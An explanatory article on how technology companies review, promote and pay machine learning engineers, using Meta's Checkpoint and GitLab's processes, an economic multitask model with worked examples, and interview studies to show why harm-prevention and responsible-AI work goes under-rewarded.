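# Promotion and pay incentives for human-centred and harm-reducing work by machine learning engineers

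## How technology companies rate, promote and pay engineers

Large technology companies pay their engineers a salary, a cash bonus and equity (shares or rights to shares). All three depend to some degree on the performance review, a rating that managers give each employee once or twice a year. The rating also affects decisions about promotion, which raises all three. Companies design this system to steer effort. For example, an engineer who expects a good rating for a successful launch will look for projects that lead to one.

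Ratings tend to favour results that a manager can point to within the year, such as a new feature, more users or more revenue. Some valuable engineering produces no such result because it prevents harm, such as an injury, a leak or an unfair decision. Microsoft, Facebook and other companies have tried to reward this work too, by changing reviews, bonuses, team structures or the rules for releasing a product.

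### What the engineers do

Machine learning engineers build software that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. They gather and clean data, train a model on it, test the model, put it into a product and monitor how it behaves in use. The models rank videos, transcribe speech, screen payments for fraud or answer questions in a chat. Engineers spend much of the week on experiments, in which they show a new version to some users, compare the results with everyone else's, and keep the version if the metrics improve.

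Harm-reducing work is engineering that prevents, finds or repairs harm to users or others, including safety testing, fairness checks, data quality, privacy and abuse prevention. Suppose an engineer at a video app notices that the recommendation model, trained to predict which videos people will finish, has begun to spread clips that humiliate schoolchildren. She trains a second model to detect these clips and lowers their ranking. Total viewing time falls slightly, and the children in the clips never learn what she did.

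An engineer on a speech-recognition team, for example, might break the error rate down by accent and find that it is twice as high for speakers from one region as for everyone else. If he then collects recordings from that region, corrects the faulty transcripts and retrains the model, the overall error rate on the team's dashboard may hardly change, because those speakers make up a small part of the test data.

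Human-centred work starts from the needs of the people who use a system or live with its results. It includes user research, accessibility and designs that keep people in charge. For example, an engineer building an alarm that warns hospital staff when a patient may soon deteriorate might spend two weeks on a ward and discover that nurses silence it because it doesn't show why it went off. She might then rebuild it so that each alert shows the readings behind it and a nurse can overrule it. That change also reduces harm, and in practice human-centred and harm-reducing work overlap a good deal.

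### One review cycle

Over the past year, the engineer at the video app, here called Ana, launched a new ranking model that raised viewing time and spent about two months on the humiliating clips. At the start of the year, she and her manager had set her goals based on the team's own targets. Many companies write such goals as "objectives and key results", a short list of aims with numbers attached. Ana's list did not include the clips because nobody knew about them then.

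The review opens with a self-assessment. GitLab, which sells tools for software developers and publishes its internal rules, gave staff from 12 to 23 January 2026 to write theirs, according to GitLab's *Talent Assessment*, covering work from February 2025 through January 2026. At Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, engineers have written 500 to 1,500 words with links to their code. Taro's *Meta*, a career site's guide that predates the company's 2026 overhaul, lists the four headings they fill in:

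- project impact, meaning business results, with shipped projects and numbers
- direction, or influence on what other people work on
- engineering excellence, such as better systems and fewer bugs
- people, which covers mentoring, interviewing and the like

Most engineers have the most to write under project impact, and Ana's ranking model fits there easily. No heading covers harm to users, but her work on the clips could also go under project impact if she has a figure for it, or under engineering excellence if she describes it as fixing a fault.

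Colleagues then comment on the engineer's work. At Meta, an engineer would ask three to eight people for feedback, and the form suggested about 250 words each. Mediaweek's *Meta revamps reviews with bigger bonuses for top staff* (2026) summarises a memo, obtained by Business Insider, in which Meta said that peer feedback took 330,000 staff hours per cycle and that fewer than a quarter of managers found it helpful.

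Next the manager proposes a rating. GitLab has three: Developing, Performing and Exceeding. It asks managers to base 60 percent of the rating on job responsibilities and 40 percent on "competencies", which include the company's values and ways of working. It also publishes the distribution it expects, with 10 percent of staff rated Developing, 60 to 65 percent Performing and 25 percent Exceeding. GitLab says this distribution is not forced and lets managers defend exceptions.

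Managers defend their proposed ratings in calibration, a meeting in which they compare ratings across teams and adjust them. At Meta, according to Taro, each level of seniority has its own meeting. The manager summarises an engineer's work in one or two minutes and proposes a rating, and the others, including some senior engineers, compare the case with those they have already heard. The ratings then go up to a vice president, who may order part of the organisation to raise or lower them to fit the budget. GitLab's *Calibration* describes a similar process for one engineering division, moving from team to group to a larger unit called a stage. GitLab's baseline is to discuss the best and worst performers live, so an engineer in the middle may never come up.

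An engineer's rating depends heavily on those two minutes. Kent Beck, a programmer who worked at Facebook and often coached colleagues after disappointing reviews, told them to read a mediocre rating as a judgement of how well their manager had told the story of their work. When Beck's own manager explained a low rating by the high expectations at Beck's level, Beck took this to mean that the manager had not wanted to be seen giving too many people high ratings.

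That pressure comes from the share of staff expected to receive each rating. Stack ranking, or ordering staff from best to worst against fixed quotas, fell out of favour years ago, but companies still sort people into rating categories, according to The Pragmatic Engineer. Under its 2022 system, Google rates staff once a year and expects 6 percent to fall in a low category, up from 2 percent, and 22 percent in the top two, down from 27 percent. Amazon aimed to lose about 6 percent of its lowest-rated office staff each year. Both companies' figures come from *Google, Meta, Salesforce, and more get tough on employee evaluations* (McGlauflin, 2023) and may have changed since.

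Pay changes come at the end of the review process. At GitLab, managers submitted final assessments by 13 March 2026, the company reviewed pay that month, and staff learned the outcome in late April. New salaries took effect on 1 May, so work an engineer did in February 2025 took about fifteen months to affect her pay.

### A promotion case

Promotion depends on a separate document, the job ladder, which lists what an engineer must show at each level of seniority. Will Larson, an engineering manager who writes as lethain, gives a common sequence: entry-level engineer (level 3), software engineer (level 4), senior engineer (level 5) and staff engineer (level 6). He considers it nearly impossible to agree on ratings or promotions without such written criteria. Engineers who want credit for work the ladder doesn't list have to argue that it should count, without a written criterion to cite.

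Suppose Ana is a level 4 engineer who wants to become a senior engineer. GitLab's *Promotions and Transfers* normally requires her to have spent at least twelve months in her current job, and she must already be working consistently at the higher level. She and her manager write a document of no more than three pages, in the third person, about her three most impactful results. For each one, they describe what changed, the business result, why it mattered to the company's goals, what she personally contributed and which company values she displayed. They also explain why the company needs someone doing this work at the higher level. If it has no such need, Ana can be ready for promotion and still have to wait.

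In GitLab's sample entry, the imaginary candidate wrote a guide to reorganising departments, a kind of work that is not obviously measurable. The business result listed is a rise in an average score, taken from a scoring system that the company introduced along with the guide.

The manager nominates an engineer for promotion but does not decide alone. Twice a year, GitLab's department leaders compare the proposed promotions, check each file against the ladder and ask colleagues in other departments for their views. Other staff can also read the file. An engineer can instead apply for an open post at a higher grade and interview for it as an outside candidate would. At Meta, promotions have also been decided in the calibration meeting that sets ratings.

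Junior engineers at Meta have also had a deadline for promotion. According to Taro, they have had 24 months to move from entry level to the next level and another 33 to reach senior engineer, and those who miss the deadline are likely to be dismissed. Meta rates engineers who stay at one level for a long time against the standard of the level above, but pays them for the level they hold. A junior engineer who spends two months on a problem that may not count towards their promotion case uses up two of the 57 months they have to reach senior engineer.

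### The bonus formula and Meta's Checkpoint

Once the rating stands, a manager at Meta has no direct say over pay, because a formula takes over. The usual one has four factors:

**Bonus = eligible earnings × target percentage × individual multiplier × company multiplier**

Facebook listed the same four factors, under slightly different names, in the 2011 bonus plan it filed with the US securities regulator. Eligible earnings are the wages the employee received during the period, including overtime and paid leave but excluding earlier bonuses and gains on shares. The target percentage depends on the position. At Meta, according to Taro, it is 10 percent for an entry-level engineer and 50 percent for a vice president. The employee's rating determines the individual multiplier.

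The company multiplier is the same for all staff and depends on how well the company meets goals that its board or a board committee chooses. According to Taro, Meta's multiplier has mostly ranged from 1.05 to 1.3, but it fell to 0.9 around the time of the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. The goals need not be financial. Fortune (2019) reported that Facebook listed progress on major social issues among its goals in 2019.

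Companies calculate bonuses differently. LinkedIn will base bonuses entirely on individual performance from 2027 (Chowdhury, 2026, *LinkedIn changes employee bonuses for 2027*). Meta calculates its top executives' bonuses from their earnings, a target percentage and company performance, according to HRD's *Meta approves bigger executive bonuses amid layoffs*.

Meta's current system for everyone else is called Checkpoint. The company announced it in January 2026 and planned to introduce it in the middle of the year, with two review cycles and two bonus payments a year and a single scale of four ratings. The table gives the shares and multipliers from the memo, as Mediaweek reports them. The last column applies the multipliers to Taro's example of a senior engineer with a salary of $220,000 and a target bonus of $33,000, assuming the same rating in both halves of the year and a company multiplier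 of 1.

| Rating | Expected share of staff | Individual multiplier | Bonus for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outstanding | about 20% | 200% | $66,000 |
| Excellent | about 70% | 115% | $37,950 |
| Needs improvement | about 7% | 50% | $16,500 |
| Not meeting expectations | about 3% | 0% | nothing |

A "Meta Award" for a small number of people carries a multiplier of 300 percent, or a bonus of $99,000 in this example. The Outstanding multiplier doubles the target bonus, not the salary. *Meta is changing its performance review to reward output over effort* (Angelo, 2026) therefore overstates the Outstanding bonus when it describes it as double an employee's pay. The shares of employees at each rating are Meta's forecast. If the forecast proved exactly right, the average individual multiplier would be 124 percent.

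Moving from Excellent to Outstanding is worth $28,050 to this engineer. A rise in the company multiplier from 1 to 1.1 is worth $3,795 at the Excellent rating, and a single engineer has little influence over it. Meta has also changed multipliers to influence behaviour. During its 2023 cost-cutting, it reduced the multiplier for "meets most expectations" on the older six-step scale from 85 to 65 percent, which Fortune (2023) linked to a wish to make people work harder.

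Meta's Checkpoint is a data tool as well as a pay scale. Early in 2026, heise online's *Meta ties employee performance to AI usage* reported that Checkpoint could draw on about 200 data points, including the number of errors in an engineer's code, and could count the lines written with the help of AI. By September, Meta had told engineers that it would not judge their impact by AI dashboards or by counts of tokens, the units used to measure AI use. A Meta spokesperson called this a clarification of existing practice, but some employees saw a real change (Cornelißen, 2026, *Meta streicht den Tokenzähler aus der Bewertung*).

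### Equity and vesting

A company grants an engineer equity worth a certain sum, which vests, or becomes the engineer's property, in instalments, usually over four years. Some companies hold back the first instalment for a full year, a waiting period called a cliff. An engineer who leaves early normally loses any unvested equity.

Meta gives new employees an initial stock grant and then a "refresher" every year. According to Taro, refreshers vest quarterly from the start, and their size rises or falls with the individual and company multipliers. Taro puts the refresher for a staff engineer who meets expectations at $274,000. Under Checkpoint, the size depends on the average of the year's two ratings, so one strong half-year no longer determines it.

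A refresher grant of $274,000 vests at $68,500 a year, and successive grants overlap. At a constant share price, an engineer who has just received her fourth annual grant of that size would lose about $685,000 in unvested stock if she resigned that day. A good rating therefore pays out over four years, and the engineer will want to stay on good terms with her employer for at least as long. Senior directors at Meta can also award rare single grants outside the formula, from about $150,000 to more than $1 million.

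### Where a reformer could step in

On paper, the easiest thing to change is what the company measures. Ana's self-assessment could have a heading for harm found or prevented, the ladder could require some of this work from every senior engineer, and the team's goals could leave room for problems that nobody foresaw in January. In its September guidance, Meta tells managers to consider output quality, speed, and the complexity and scope of the problems an engineer takes on, according to 龙 in *Meta宣布调整AI绩效考核标准，“刷Token”行为被明确否定*. Work like Ana's on the clips would have to count as quality or complexity, and it would rate poorly on speed if it delayed a release.

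A company could also change who rates engineers, since different people can rate the same evidence differently. Ana's rating depends on her manager, a few colleagues, a group of other managers and a vice president, all of whom may be accountable for viewing time. The company could include a safety specialist in calibration, ask for comments from the moderators who deal with the clips, or have safety engineers report to and be rated by a separate line of managers.

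A company can tie any factor in the pay formula to safety goals. Including them in the individual rating gives an engineer a strong incentive, but somebody must decide who deserves the credit. The company multiplier avoids that decision but gives each person only a weak incentive. Equity and one-off awards allow a company to pay later, once it knows whether a product did damage.

The power to stop a launch is not part of the pay system, but it can affect ratings and bonuses. Many companies require products to pass release gates, which are checks for privacy, security or legal risk, before launch. At the video app, somebody has to decide whether Ana's new ranking model may launch while the humiliating clips are still spreading. If that person is her manager, whose rating also counts the launch, a delay hurts both their ratings. The company could give the decision to a reviewer whose rating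 and bonus do not depend on the launch date.

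## Why measured output crowds out harm prevention

An engineer may do less to prevent harm when her company pays more for launches, even if she cares about the harm as much as before. Economists call this the multitask problem, in which rewarding a task that is easy to measure draws effort away from one that is hard to measure. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gave the problem its standard mathematical form. The paper begins with a dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents preferred a fixed salary because they expected teachers to neglect what the tests left out, such as curiosity and creative thinking.

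Earlier economic models gave the employee a single task. In these models, a stronger reward produced more work, and its main drawback was that it made pay depend more on luck, which most people dislike. Economists who used these models struggled to explain why so many employees receive a fixed wage, but adding a second task offers an explanation.

### Ana's two tasks

Suppose that Ana, the engineer at the video app, divides her effort between shipping (t1) and preventing harm (t2). The company can measure what she ships, with some luck mixed in, but has no measure of prevention. Her payoff is:

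**Payoff = salary + b·t1 + m·t2 − ½(t1² + t2²) − g·t1·t2**

- b is the pay rate, or what one more unit of measured output brings her in bonus, equity and chances of promotion.
- m is her inner motive, the satisfaction she gets from a unit of prevention even if nobody pays for it.
- ½(t1² + t2²) is what the effort costs her. Because of the squares, each further unit is more tiring than the last.
- g describes how the tasks interact, and lies between −1 and 1. Above zero, work on one task makes work on the other more costly, for instance because both need the same free afternoons.

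Ana adds effort to each task until one more unit would cost her as much as it brings her. For shipping, that point comes when b = t1 + g·t2, and for prevention when m = t2 + g·t1. Solving the two equations together gives:

**t1 = (b − g·m) / (1 − g²)**

**t2 = (m − g·b) / (1 − g²)**

In the formula, prevention effort falls as the pay rate b rises. With g = 0.5, m = 0.4 and b = 0.4, Ana puts 0.27 units of effort into shipping and 0.27 into prevention. If the company doubles b to 0.8, her shipping effort triples to 0.8 and her prevention effort drops to zero, although her inner motive m is still 0.4. Her total effort rises by half, so a manager who looked only at her launches and hours would see an improvement.

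The table repeats the calculation for other pay rates and for tasks that don't compete. Each cell gives shipping first, then prevention.

| Pay rate b | Tasks compete (g = 0.5) | No interaction (g = 0) | Tasks help each other (g = −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 and 0.40 | 0.20 and 0.40 | 0.53 and 0.67 |
| 0.4 | 0.27 and 0.27 | 0.40 and 0.40 | 0.80 and 0.80 |
| 0.6 | 0.53 and 0.13 | 0.60 and 0.40 | 1.07 and 0.93 |
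| 0.8 | 0.80 and 0 | 0.80 and 0.40 | 1.33 and 1.07 |

When g is below zero, paying more for shipping also increases prevention. This could happen if Ana builds a monitoring tool to catch faults before a launch and the same tool shows her which clips are spreading. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that this requires work on one task to make the other easier for the employee. It isn't enough that a safer app earns the company more money. Automated tests and clean data may well make Ana's other task easier, but two months spent tracing humiliating clips probably won't.

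### How much to pay for shipping

The company has to weigh the shipping it gains against the prevention it loses. With the costs in this example, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best pay rate becomes:

**b = (B1 − g·B2) / (1 + r·σ²·(1 − g²))**

The company gains B1 from one more unit of shipping and B2 from one more unit of prevention. Ana's dislike of risk is r, and σ² is the amount of luck in her measured output. Suppose B1 is 1 and Ana doesn't mind risk, so r is zero. If prevention were worth nothing to the company, the best pay rate would be 1. If prevention is worth as much as shipping, the best rate is 0.5, and Ana puts 0.4 into shipping and 0.2 into prevention.

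The formula holds only while Ana does some shipping and some prevention, so the company should also compare this result with giving up on prevention. In this example, once B2 falls below about 0.75, the company and Ana together gain more from a pay rate of 1 and no prevention. A company that valued prevention at 70 percent of shipping would therefore be acting rationally if it got no prevention. B2 also counts only the company's own gains, so it includes the humiliation of the children in the clips only as far as that drives away users, leads to fines or harms the company's reputation.

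### Weaker rewards, better measures or separate jobs

The simplest remedy is to reduce the bonus for measured output. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when part of the work is easy to measure. They give the example of home renovation contracts, which rarely include a bonus for finishing on time. They explain that the owner can't measure the builder's courtesy or attention to detail, and a bonus for speed would draw effort away from both. Commercial buyers are better able to specify and check quality, and their contracts often do reward timely completion.

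This result needs strong assumptions. The unmeasured work must be essential, the two kinds of work must compete fully for the builder's attention, and the builder must be willing to do some work without a bonus. In Ana's case, cutting b from 0.8 to 0.4 restores 0.27 units of prevention but reduces her shipping by two-thirds. It restores prevention only because she cares about it. An engineer with no inner motive (m = 0) and competing tasks does no prevention at any pay rate, so paying them less for launches would only reduce launches.

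A company that can measure prevention could pay for it directly, at a rate p. Ana's motive for prevention then becomes m + p. To keep her prevention at 0.27 while b rises from 0.4 to 0.8, the company must set p at 0.2, and her shipping still rises to 0.67. In general, p has to rise by g times the increase in b. But a year without an incident may be due to good work or good luck, so rewarding it makes Ana's pay riskier.

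A manager's judgement can also correct for some of the distortion in objective measures. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1993), in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, studied bonuses that combine the two. An employee can't easily enforce a promise to pay for work that only a manager can judge, but the company keeps such a promise because it wants the relationship to continue. If the objective measures are nearly perfect, the company can manage well enough without the employee's trust, and the promise is no longer credible. Baker and colleagues found that in other circumstances, better objective measures make the relationship more valuable and let the company rely more on judgement.

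The remaining remedy is to give the tasks to different people. If Ana only ships, she chooses t1 = b. A colleague with the same inner motive who only prevents harm chooses t2 = m, or 0.4, whatever the company pays Ana. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that, even with two identical employees, the employer should give one the tasks that are hardest to measure and the other the easiest. The employee with the easily measured tasks should have stronger incentives and work harder, while a larger salary can make up for the other's weaker incentives.

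Holmstrom and Milgrom warn that their model lets employers divide up work more freely than they really can. A factory worker can always trade care for speed, so an employer can't make one person responsible for quality and another for quantity. Much harm prevention can't be separated from other work either. Whoever chooses the training data for Ana's ranking model affects both how well it predicts and whom it hurts. Splitting the work would also lose any benefit of having one person do both tasks when doing one helps with the other.

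An employer can also restrict activities that compete with the unmeasured task. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that when performance is hard to measure, employers should place more limits on personal business during working hours. A release gate applies the same idea to engineers, since it reduces what an engineer can gain by neglecting prevention.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's evidence comes from comparing how firms organise themselves. Erin Anderson and David Schmittlein found that electronics companies tended to employ their own salespeople, rather than use independent agents, where individual sales were hard to measure. In fast food, franchisees kept at least 90 percent of extra sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive. Both patterns fit the theory, but they don't rule out other explanations, and neither shows an employee dropping a task after a change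 in pay.

### When the measure itself is misleading

Viewing time omits Ana's work on the clips, and it also falls slightly when she lowers their ranking, so prevention reduces her measured output. If each unit of prevention takes away 0.1 units of measured output, her motive for prevention falls from m to m − 0.1·b. At b = 0.4, she does 0.21 units of prevention instead of 0.27, and she stops altogether at a pay rate of about 0.67 instead of 0.8. More free time wouldn't solve this, because her prevention now falls as b rises even with g at zero.

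The economist George Baker analysed measures of this kind in 1992. In his model, a measure's usefulness depends on whether the actions that raise it also raise the firm's value. A measure can track the firm's value closely and still fail this test. For example, viewing time and profit may rise together for years because both depend on the number of users, even though misleading video titles increase only viewing time. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes each measure by how much it distorts effort and how much risk it puts on the employee.

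Making a performance measure less sensitive to events outside an employee's control often makes it a worse guide to what the company wants, and vice versa. *Performance Measure Properties and Incentives* (2007) gives the example of a chief executive whose firm can judge them by its share price or its accounts. The share price depends heavily on things the executive can't control. The accounts are less exposed to outside events, but rewarding good accounting results may encourage short-term thinking. A company that pays engineers faces a similar choice between the company multiplier, which is broad but largely outside their control, and their own team's metrics, which omit most harm.

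The management scholar Steven Kerr made a broader complaint in a 1975 essay on "the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B". Kerr wrote that universities hope for good teaching but reward research. Kerr also noted that American soldiers in the Second World War could go home once the war was won, while those in Vietnam went home when their tour ended, whether or not the war had been won. Kerr's remedy was to find out what an organisation actually rewards and align those rewards with what it wants.

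Matching pay to the goal may not be enough, however. *On the folly of hoping for A* (2008), a reply to Kerr's followers, criticises research on accounting and control for reducing the reward system to incentive pay and neglecting the other ways companies influence behaviour. A prevention bonus would give Ana a reason to look for harm, but she would have no means of finding it unless her company also gave her access to the moderators' data.

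Goodhart's law raises a further problem for anyone who wants to pay for prevention. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. In the popular version, a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 giving students the answers to statewide tests to improve a performance rating. The scores had been some evidence of the students' skills until the teacher had a reason to raise them without improving those skills.

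Goodhart's law and the multitask problem call for different responses. In Ana's worked example, the measure of shipping stays accurate while prevention disappears, so the company needs to look at what it isn't measuring. Under Goodhart's law, the measure itself becomes unreliable. If the video app paid a team for a fall in reports of bullying, the team could protect children or make the report button harder to find. Reports would fall either way, so the company would need other evidence, such as a user survey, to tell which had happened.

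### Careers and delayed harm

Lowering the bonus for launches changes only part of b. Holmstrom pointed out in his theory of career concerns, first published in 1982, that people have a reason to work hard even without a bonus, because their results shape what employers believe about their ability and therefore what they can earn later. Employers can learn only from results they see. If half of Ana's b of 0.8 comes from promotion and outside job offers, the company could abolish her bonus and still leave b at 0.4. In the worked example, this would keep her prevention a third below the 0.4 she would do if nobody rewarded shipping. Engineers' own accounts of promotion, discussed later, give some evidence of how large that part of b is.

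Career concerns discourage prevention more when harm takes time to appear. A launch counts in the next review, but the harm it causes may take years to become visible, and by then the engineer may have moved to another team. Suppose the harm appears after two years and a quarter of the team leaves each year. Ana then has a 56 percent chance of still being there. If the company pays for low harm only to engineers still on the team, the p of 0.2 that kept her prevention steady would have to rise to about 0.36. If the harm takes three years to appear, her chance falls to 42 percent and p would have to be about 0.47.

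An engineer who inherits another engineer's ranking model will look responsible for any harm that surfaces. Promotion deadlines like Meta's also discourage prevention, because averting harm that would have appeared in the third year does not help an engineer whose promotion is decided after two years.

Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that employees keep the same tasks throughout, and list job rotation as a topic for later work. They consider their model best suited to pay over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year, so it fits a bonus cycle well but not a career.

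### Does pay weaken the inner motive?

Ana's inner motive m stayed at 0.4 however much the company paid her. Psychologists have long argued that pay can reduce inner motivation, an effect known as crowding out. If raising b from 0.4 to 0.6 also lowered m from 0.4 to 0.3, her prevention would fall to zero instead of the 0.13 in the table.

In a classic 1971 experiment, the psychologist Edward Deci had college students play with a puzzle called Soma in three sessions. In the second session, he paid one group for each solution and the other nothing. In the third, he paid nobody, and the students he had paid earlier spent less free time on the puzzle than the others. Deci concluded that they had come to see money as their reason for playing, and so had less reason to play when the payments stopped.

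Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan later pooled 128 studies in *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (1999). Rewards for taking part reduced the time that people later chose to spend on the activity by 0.40 standard deviations. Rewards for finishing reduced it by 0.36, and rewards for doing well by 0.28. A drop of 0.40 means that the average rewarded person spent less time on the activity than about two-thirds of those who received nothing. Rewards also reduced how interesting people said the task was, but by less: 0.15 for taking part and 0.17 for finishing. Praise increased motivation.

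These experiments mostly measured what people did after the reward had ended. In *Pay Enough*, Gneezy and Rustichini (1998) tested what people do while the reward is on offer. They gave 160 students at the University of Haifa a 50-question test, similar to an IQ test, and paid each a fixed 60 shekels for turning up. One group of 40 received nothing more, and the others received 0.1 (about three US cents), 1 or 3 shekels for each correct answer.

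| Pay per correct answer | Average correct answers |
|---|---|
| nothing | 28.4 |
| 0.1 shekels | 23.1 |
| 1 shekel | 34.7 |
| 3 shekels | 34.1 |

In a second experiment, pairs of teenagers went door to door collecting for charity. Unpaid pairs collected 239 shekels on average, those promised 1 percent of their takings collected 154, and those promised 10 percent collected 219. In both experiments, people offered a small payment did worse than people offered none. The drops are significant only at the 10 percent level, and much of the gap in the test came from students who barely tried, with 11 in the low-paid group and 6 in the unpaid group answering fewer than 16 questions. According to a critique quoted by Decision Science News, the best and worst students within each of the two better-paid groups differed by 34 answers, far more than the groups differed from each other.

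Gneezy and Rustichini also asked 53 other students to act as employers, who would earn a shekel for each correct answer a test-taker gave. They could give the test-taker a tenth of each shekel, and 46 did, although unpaid test-takers performed better than those paid this amount. Executives who decide on a small bonus for prevention could easily make the same mistake. In Ana's example, a payment p that reduces her inner motive by an amount d helps only if p is larger than d.

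A small payment might discourage people because of what they infer from the offer, an explanation that Dessi and Rustichini (2011) set out to test against another. An employer who offers money for a task may know that it is hard or boring, and the employee may draw that conclusion. Engineers who volunteered for safety checks might reconsider if the company began to pay for them like overtime. The timing of a reward may matter too. According to Gneezy and Rustichini's review of earlier work, people who learned about a reward only after finishing showed no loss of motivation, and neither did people on a fixed payment. This supports unannounced awards, though engineers will start to expect them if the company gives them regularly.

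Other researchers dispute how common crowding out is. *Pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation* (Cameron, Banko and Pierce) defends a 1994 meta-analysis by Cameron and Pierce, which found that the negative effects were limited and easy to prevent in practice. *Extrinsic rewards and intrinsic motivation in education* (Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 2001) calls that meta-analysis seriously flawed. Most of the disputed studies used tasks very unlike engineering. *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?* (Promberger and Marteau, 2013) notes that virtually all of them tested persistence at simple tasks such as puzzles or drawing, often with children.

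A field test with volunteers found no such harm to output. For *Do Monetary Incentives Undermine Performance on Intrinsically Enjoyable Tasks?*, Esteves-Sorenson and Broce (2022) recruited people to taste and rate cookies for what they believed was ordinary market research. Volunteers paid 75 cents per cookie rated 62 percent more cookies than unpaid volunteers, Esteves-Sorenson explained in an interview with Madrian, *If You Pay a Mouse To Eat a Cookie*. When the money unexpectedly stopped in a second session, they still rated slightly more than the unpaid volunteers. But their ratings seemed to become sloppier, perhaps in retaliation, and a researcher who counted only cookies would have missed this. Esteves-Sorenson and Broce also reviewed more than 100 earlier tests and found that a typical one had only 15 participants and that none reported all three of output, speed and time spent.

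Some recent results do support crowding out. *Demotivating incentives and motivation crowding out in charitable giving* (Chao, 2017) reported it among donors, and Holzmeister and colleagues replicated the finding in 2024. In *Vaccine Incentives Harm Intrinsic Motivation* (2025), an experiment with 513 vaccine-hesitant adults, one in seven would accept a COVID-19 vaccine without payment but declined it when asked to consider being paid. Mentioning money also lowered the vaccine's perceived safety by 9 percentage points. Crowding out therefore seems to occur only in some settings, perhaps partly because of the moral or personal meaning of the act. If so, it is more likely to affect harm prevention than cookie tasting.

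*Intrinsic Motivation and Extrinsic Incentives Jointly Predict Performance* (Cerasoli et al., 2014) pooled data on 212,468 people at school, at work and in physical activities. It found that inner motivation better predicted how well people performed, while incentives better predicted how much they produced. Inner motivation also mattered less to performance when rewards depended directly on performance. This pattern would be expected if companies pay for quantity and rely on conscience for quality, although a correlation across studies can't show that pay caused it.

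Economists may also overestimate how much pay affects measured work. In *Financial Incentives and Performance*, Cala, Havranek and colleagues (2022) collected 1,568 estimates from 44 economics studies. After correcting for the tendency of journals and researchers to report positive results, they found that pay had about zero effect on performance in field experiments and a small effect in laboratory experiments, with a correlation of 0.07. If engineers responded as weakly, doubling b would not triple Ana's shipping or eliminate her prevention work. Both the damage from launch bonuses and the benefit of prevention bonuses would be smaller than in the worked example.

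That evidence deserves weight, but it covers tasks such as schoolwork, games and giving blood, where the experimenter usually chose the task and measured how well people did it. Ana can respond to her company's rewards by choosing a different project, without working any harder. Her possible rewards also include a promotion, which would raise her pay for years.

The multitask problem also arises in prosocial work, meaning work that benefits others. *Incentives for prosocial activities*, a review in IZA World of Labor, finds that payments often increase the activity they reward, at a reasonable cost, but can draw people away from other valuable activities. A bonus for fixing privacy faults might get those faults fixed but leave Ana less time for the clips.

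## What promotion rewards in AI teams, as practitioners report it

Companies don't publish their promotion decisions, so outsiders have to rely on what employees tell researchers about which work leads to promotion. Most of these accounts come from people who work on responsible AI, the industry's name for organised work on the fairness, transparency, privacy and safety of AI products. Responsible AI covers much of the harm-reducing work that machine learning engineers do.

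*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, August 2026) reviews 161 studies of practitioners published between 2019 and August 2025. More than 120 of them report that companies rank responsible AI below other AI development. The review is the broadest recent account, but it rests mostly on what people told researchers. Of the studies, 106 used interviews, with 27 participants on average, three observed people at work, and two ran controlled experiments.

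Low priority means that managers assign engineers to the main model first and leave few for fairness testing. Responsible AI staff often have to fit their checks into the product team's timetable and budget, and leaders push back when a check would cost money or delay a launch. Deng and colleagues also cite eight studies in which practitioners said that many of their colleagues avoided responsible AI and chose work with more resources. Ana, the engineer at the video app, faces this kind of choice when she decides whether to spend two months on the humiliating clips.

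The figure of 120 is a count of papers, not of companies or engineers, and a paper could be included whether one interviewee complained or all of them did. Deng and colleagues also count more than 120 papers that found a lack of expertise, so many of the papers must report both problems. A company may also neglect a kind of work and still be willing to promote the people who do it. The individual studies address promotion more directly.

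### Volunteers and the performance review

For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019, when few companies had responsible AI teams. Eleven of the 26 did the work as volunteers, on top of their official jobs. One interviewee said many volunteers had trouble fitting this work into their performance evaluations. In several cases, the company set up a full-time team only after volunteers found possible bias in a model that was about to go into use. Some of these volunteers risked their careers.

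Most interviewees said that their companies measured them on work that brought in revenue. Those on product teams often had to restate their results as clicks, new users or churn (the rate at which customers leave). Some argued that fixing a problem before launch costs much less than fixing it afterwards, which gave them a financial figure to cite in a review. Rakova and colleagues also heard that companies rewarded complex technical solutions whether or not the problem needed one. Such a system would give little credit to an engineer who makes a model fairer by deleting one harmful input.

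The other 15 interviewees had official responsible AI roles, and companies had hired eight of them from outside for those roles. So companies paid for this work when it was somebody's whole job. The difficulty with reviews was greatest for people whose job descriptions covered other work, as most machine learning engineers' do.

A few organisations had begun to reward internal teaching and risk-taking for the public good. When Rakova and colleagues asked what an ideal company would do, interviewees wanted product teams' performance indicators to include responsible AI and reviews to consider qualitative work. The study had no way of testing these hopes.

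### Launches, metrics and career risk

By 2022, more companies had dedicated teams, but the people in them described similar obstacles. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, mostly current or former responsible AI staff at technology companies, and on about 40 hours spent at talks, conferences and webinars in 2022. Colleagues usually welcomed the ethics staff and agreed with their aims, but problems arose when a recommendation threatened a launch date.

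Product managers controlled the time and money that a fairness check needed, and senior leaders set the launch dates, partly to beat investors' expectations. Teams often asked for an ethics review only after they had trained the model, when a serious objection meant rushed work or a delay. An interviewee whom Ali and colleagues call Sam said nobody was hostile to her suggestions, but teams told her they had to get to launch.

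Metrics strengthened this pressure. Many companies have a "North Star" metric, a main figure, such as monthly users, that each team bases its own targets on. Dave, who worked in trust and safety, said quarterly goals got in the way no matter how much people wanted to do a good job. Somebody had told him early on that everything would change if the chief executive made fairness one of the North Star metrics.

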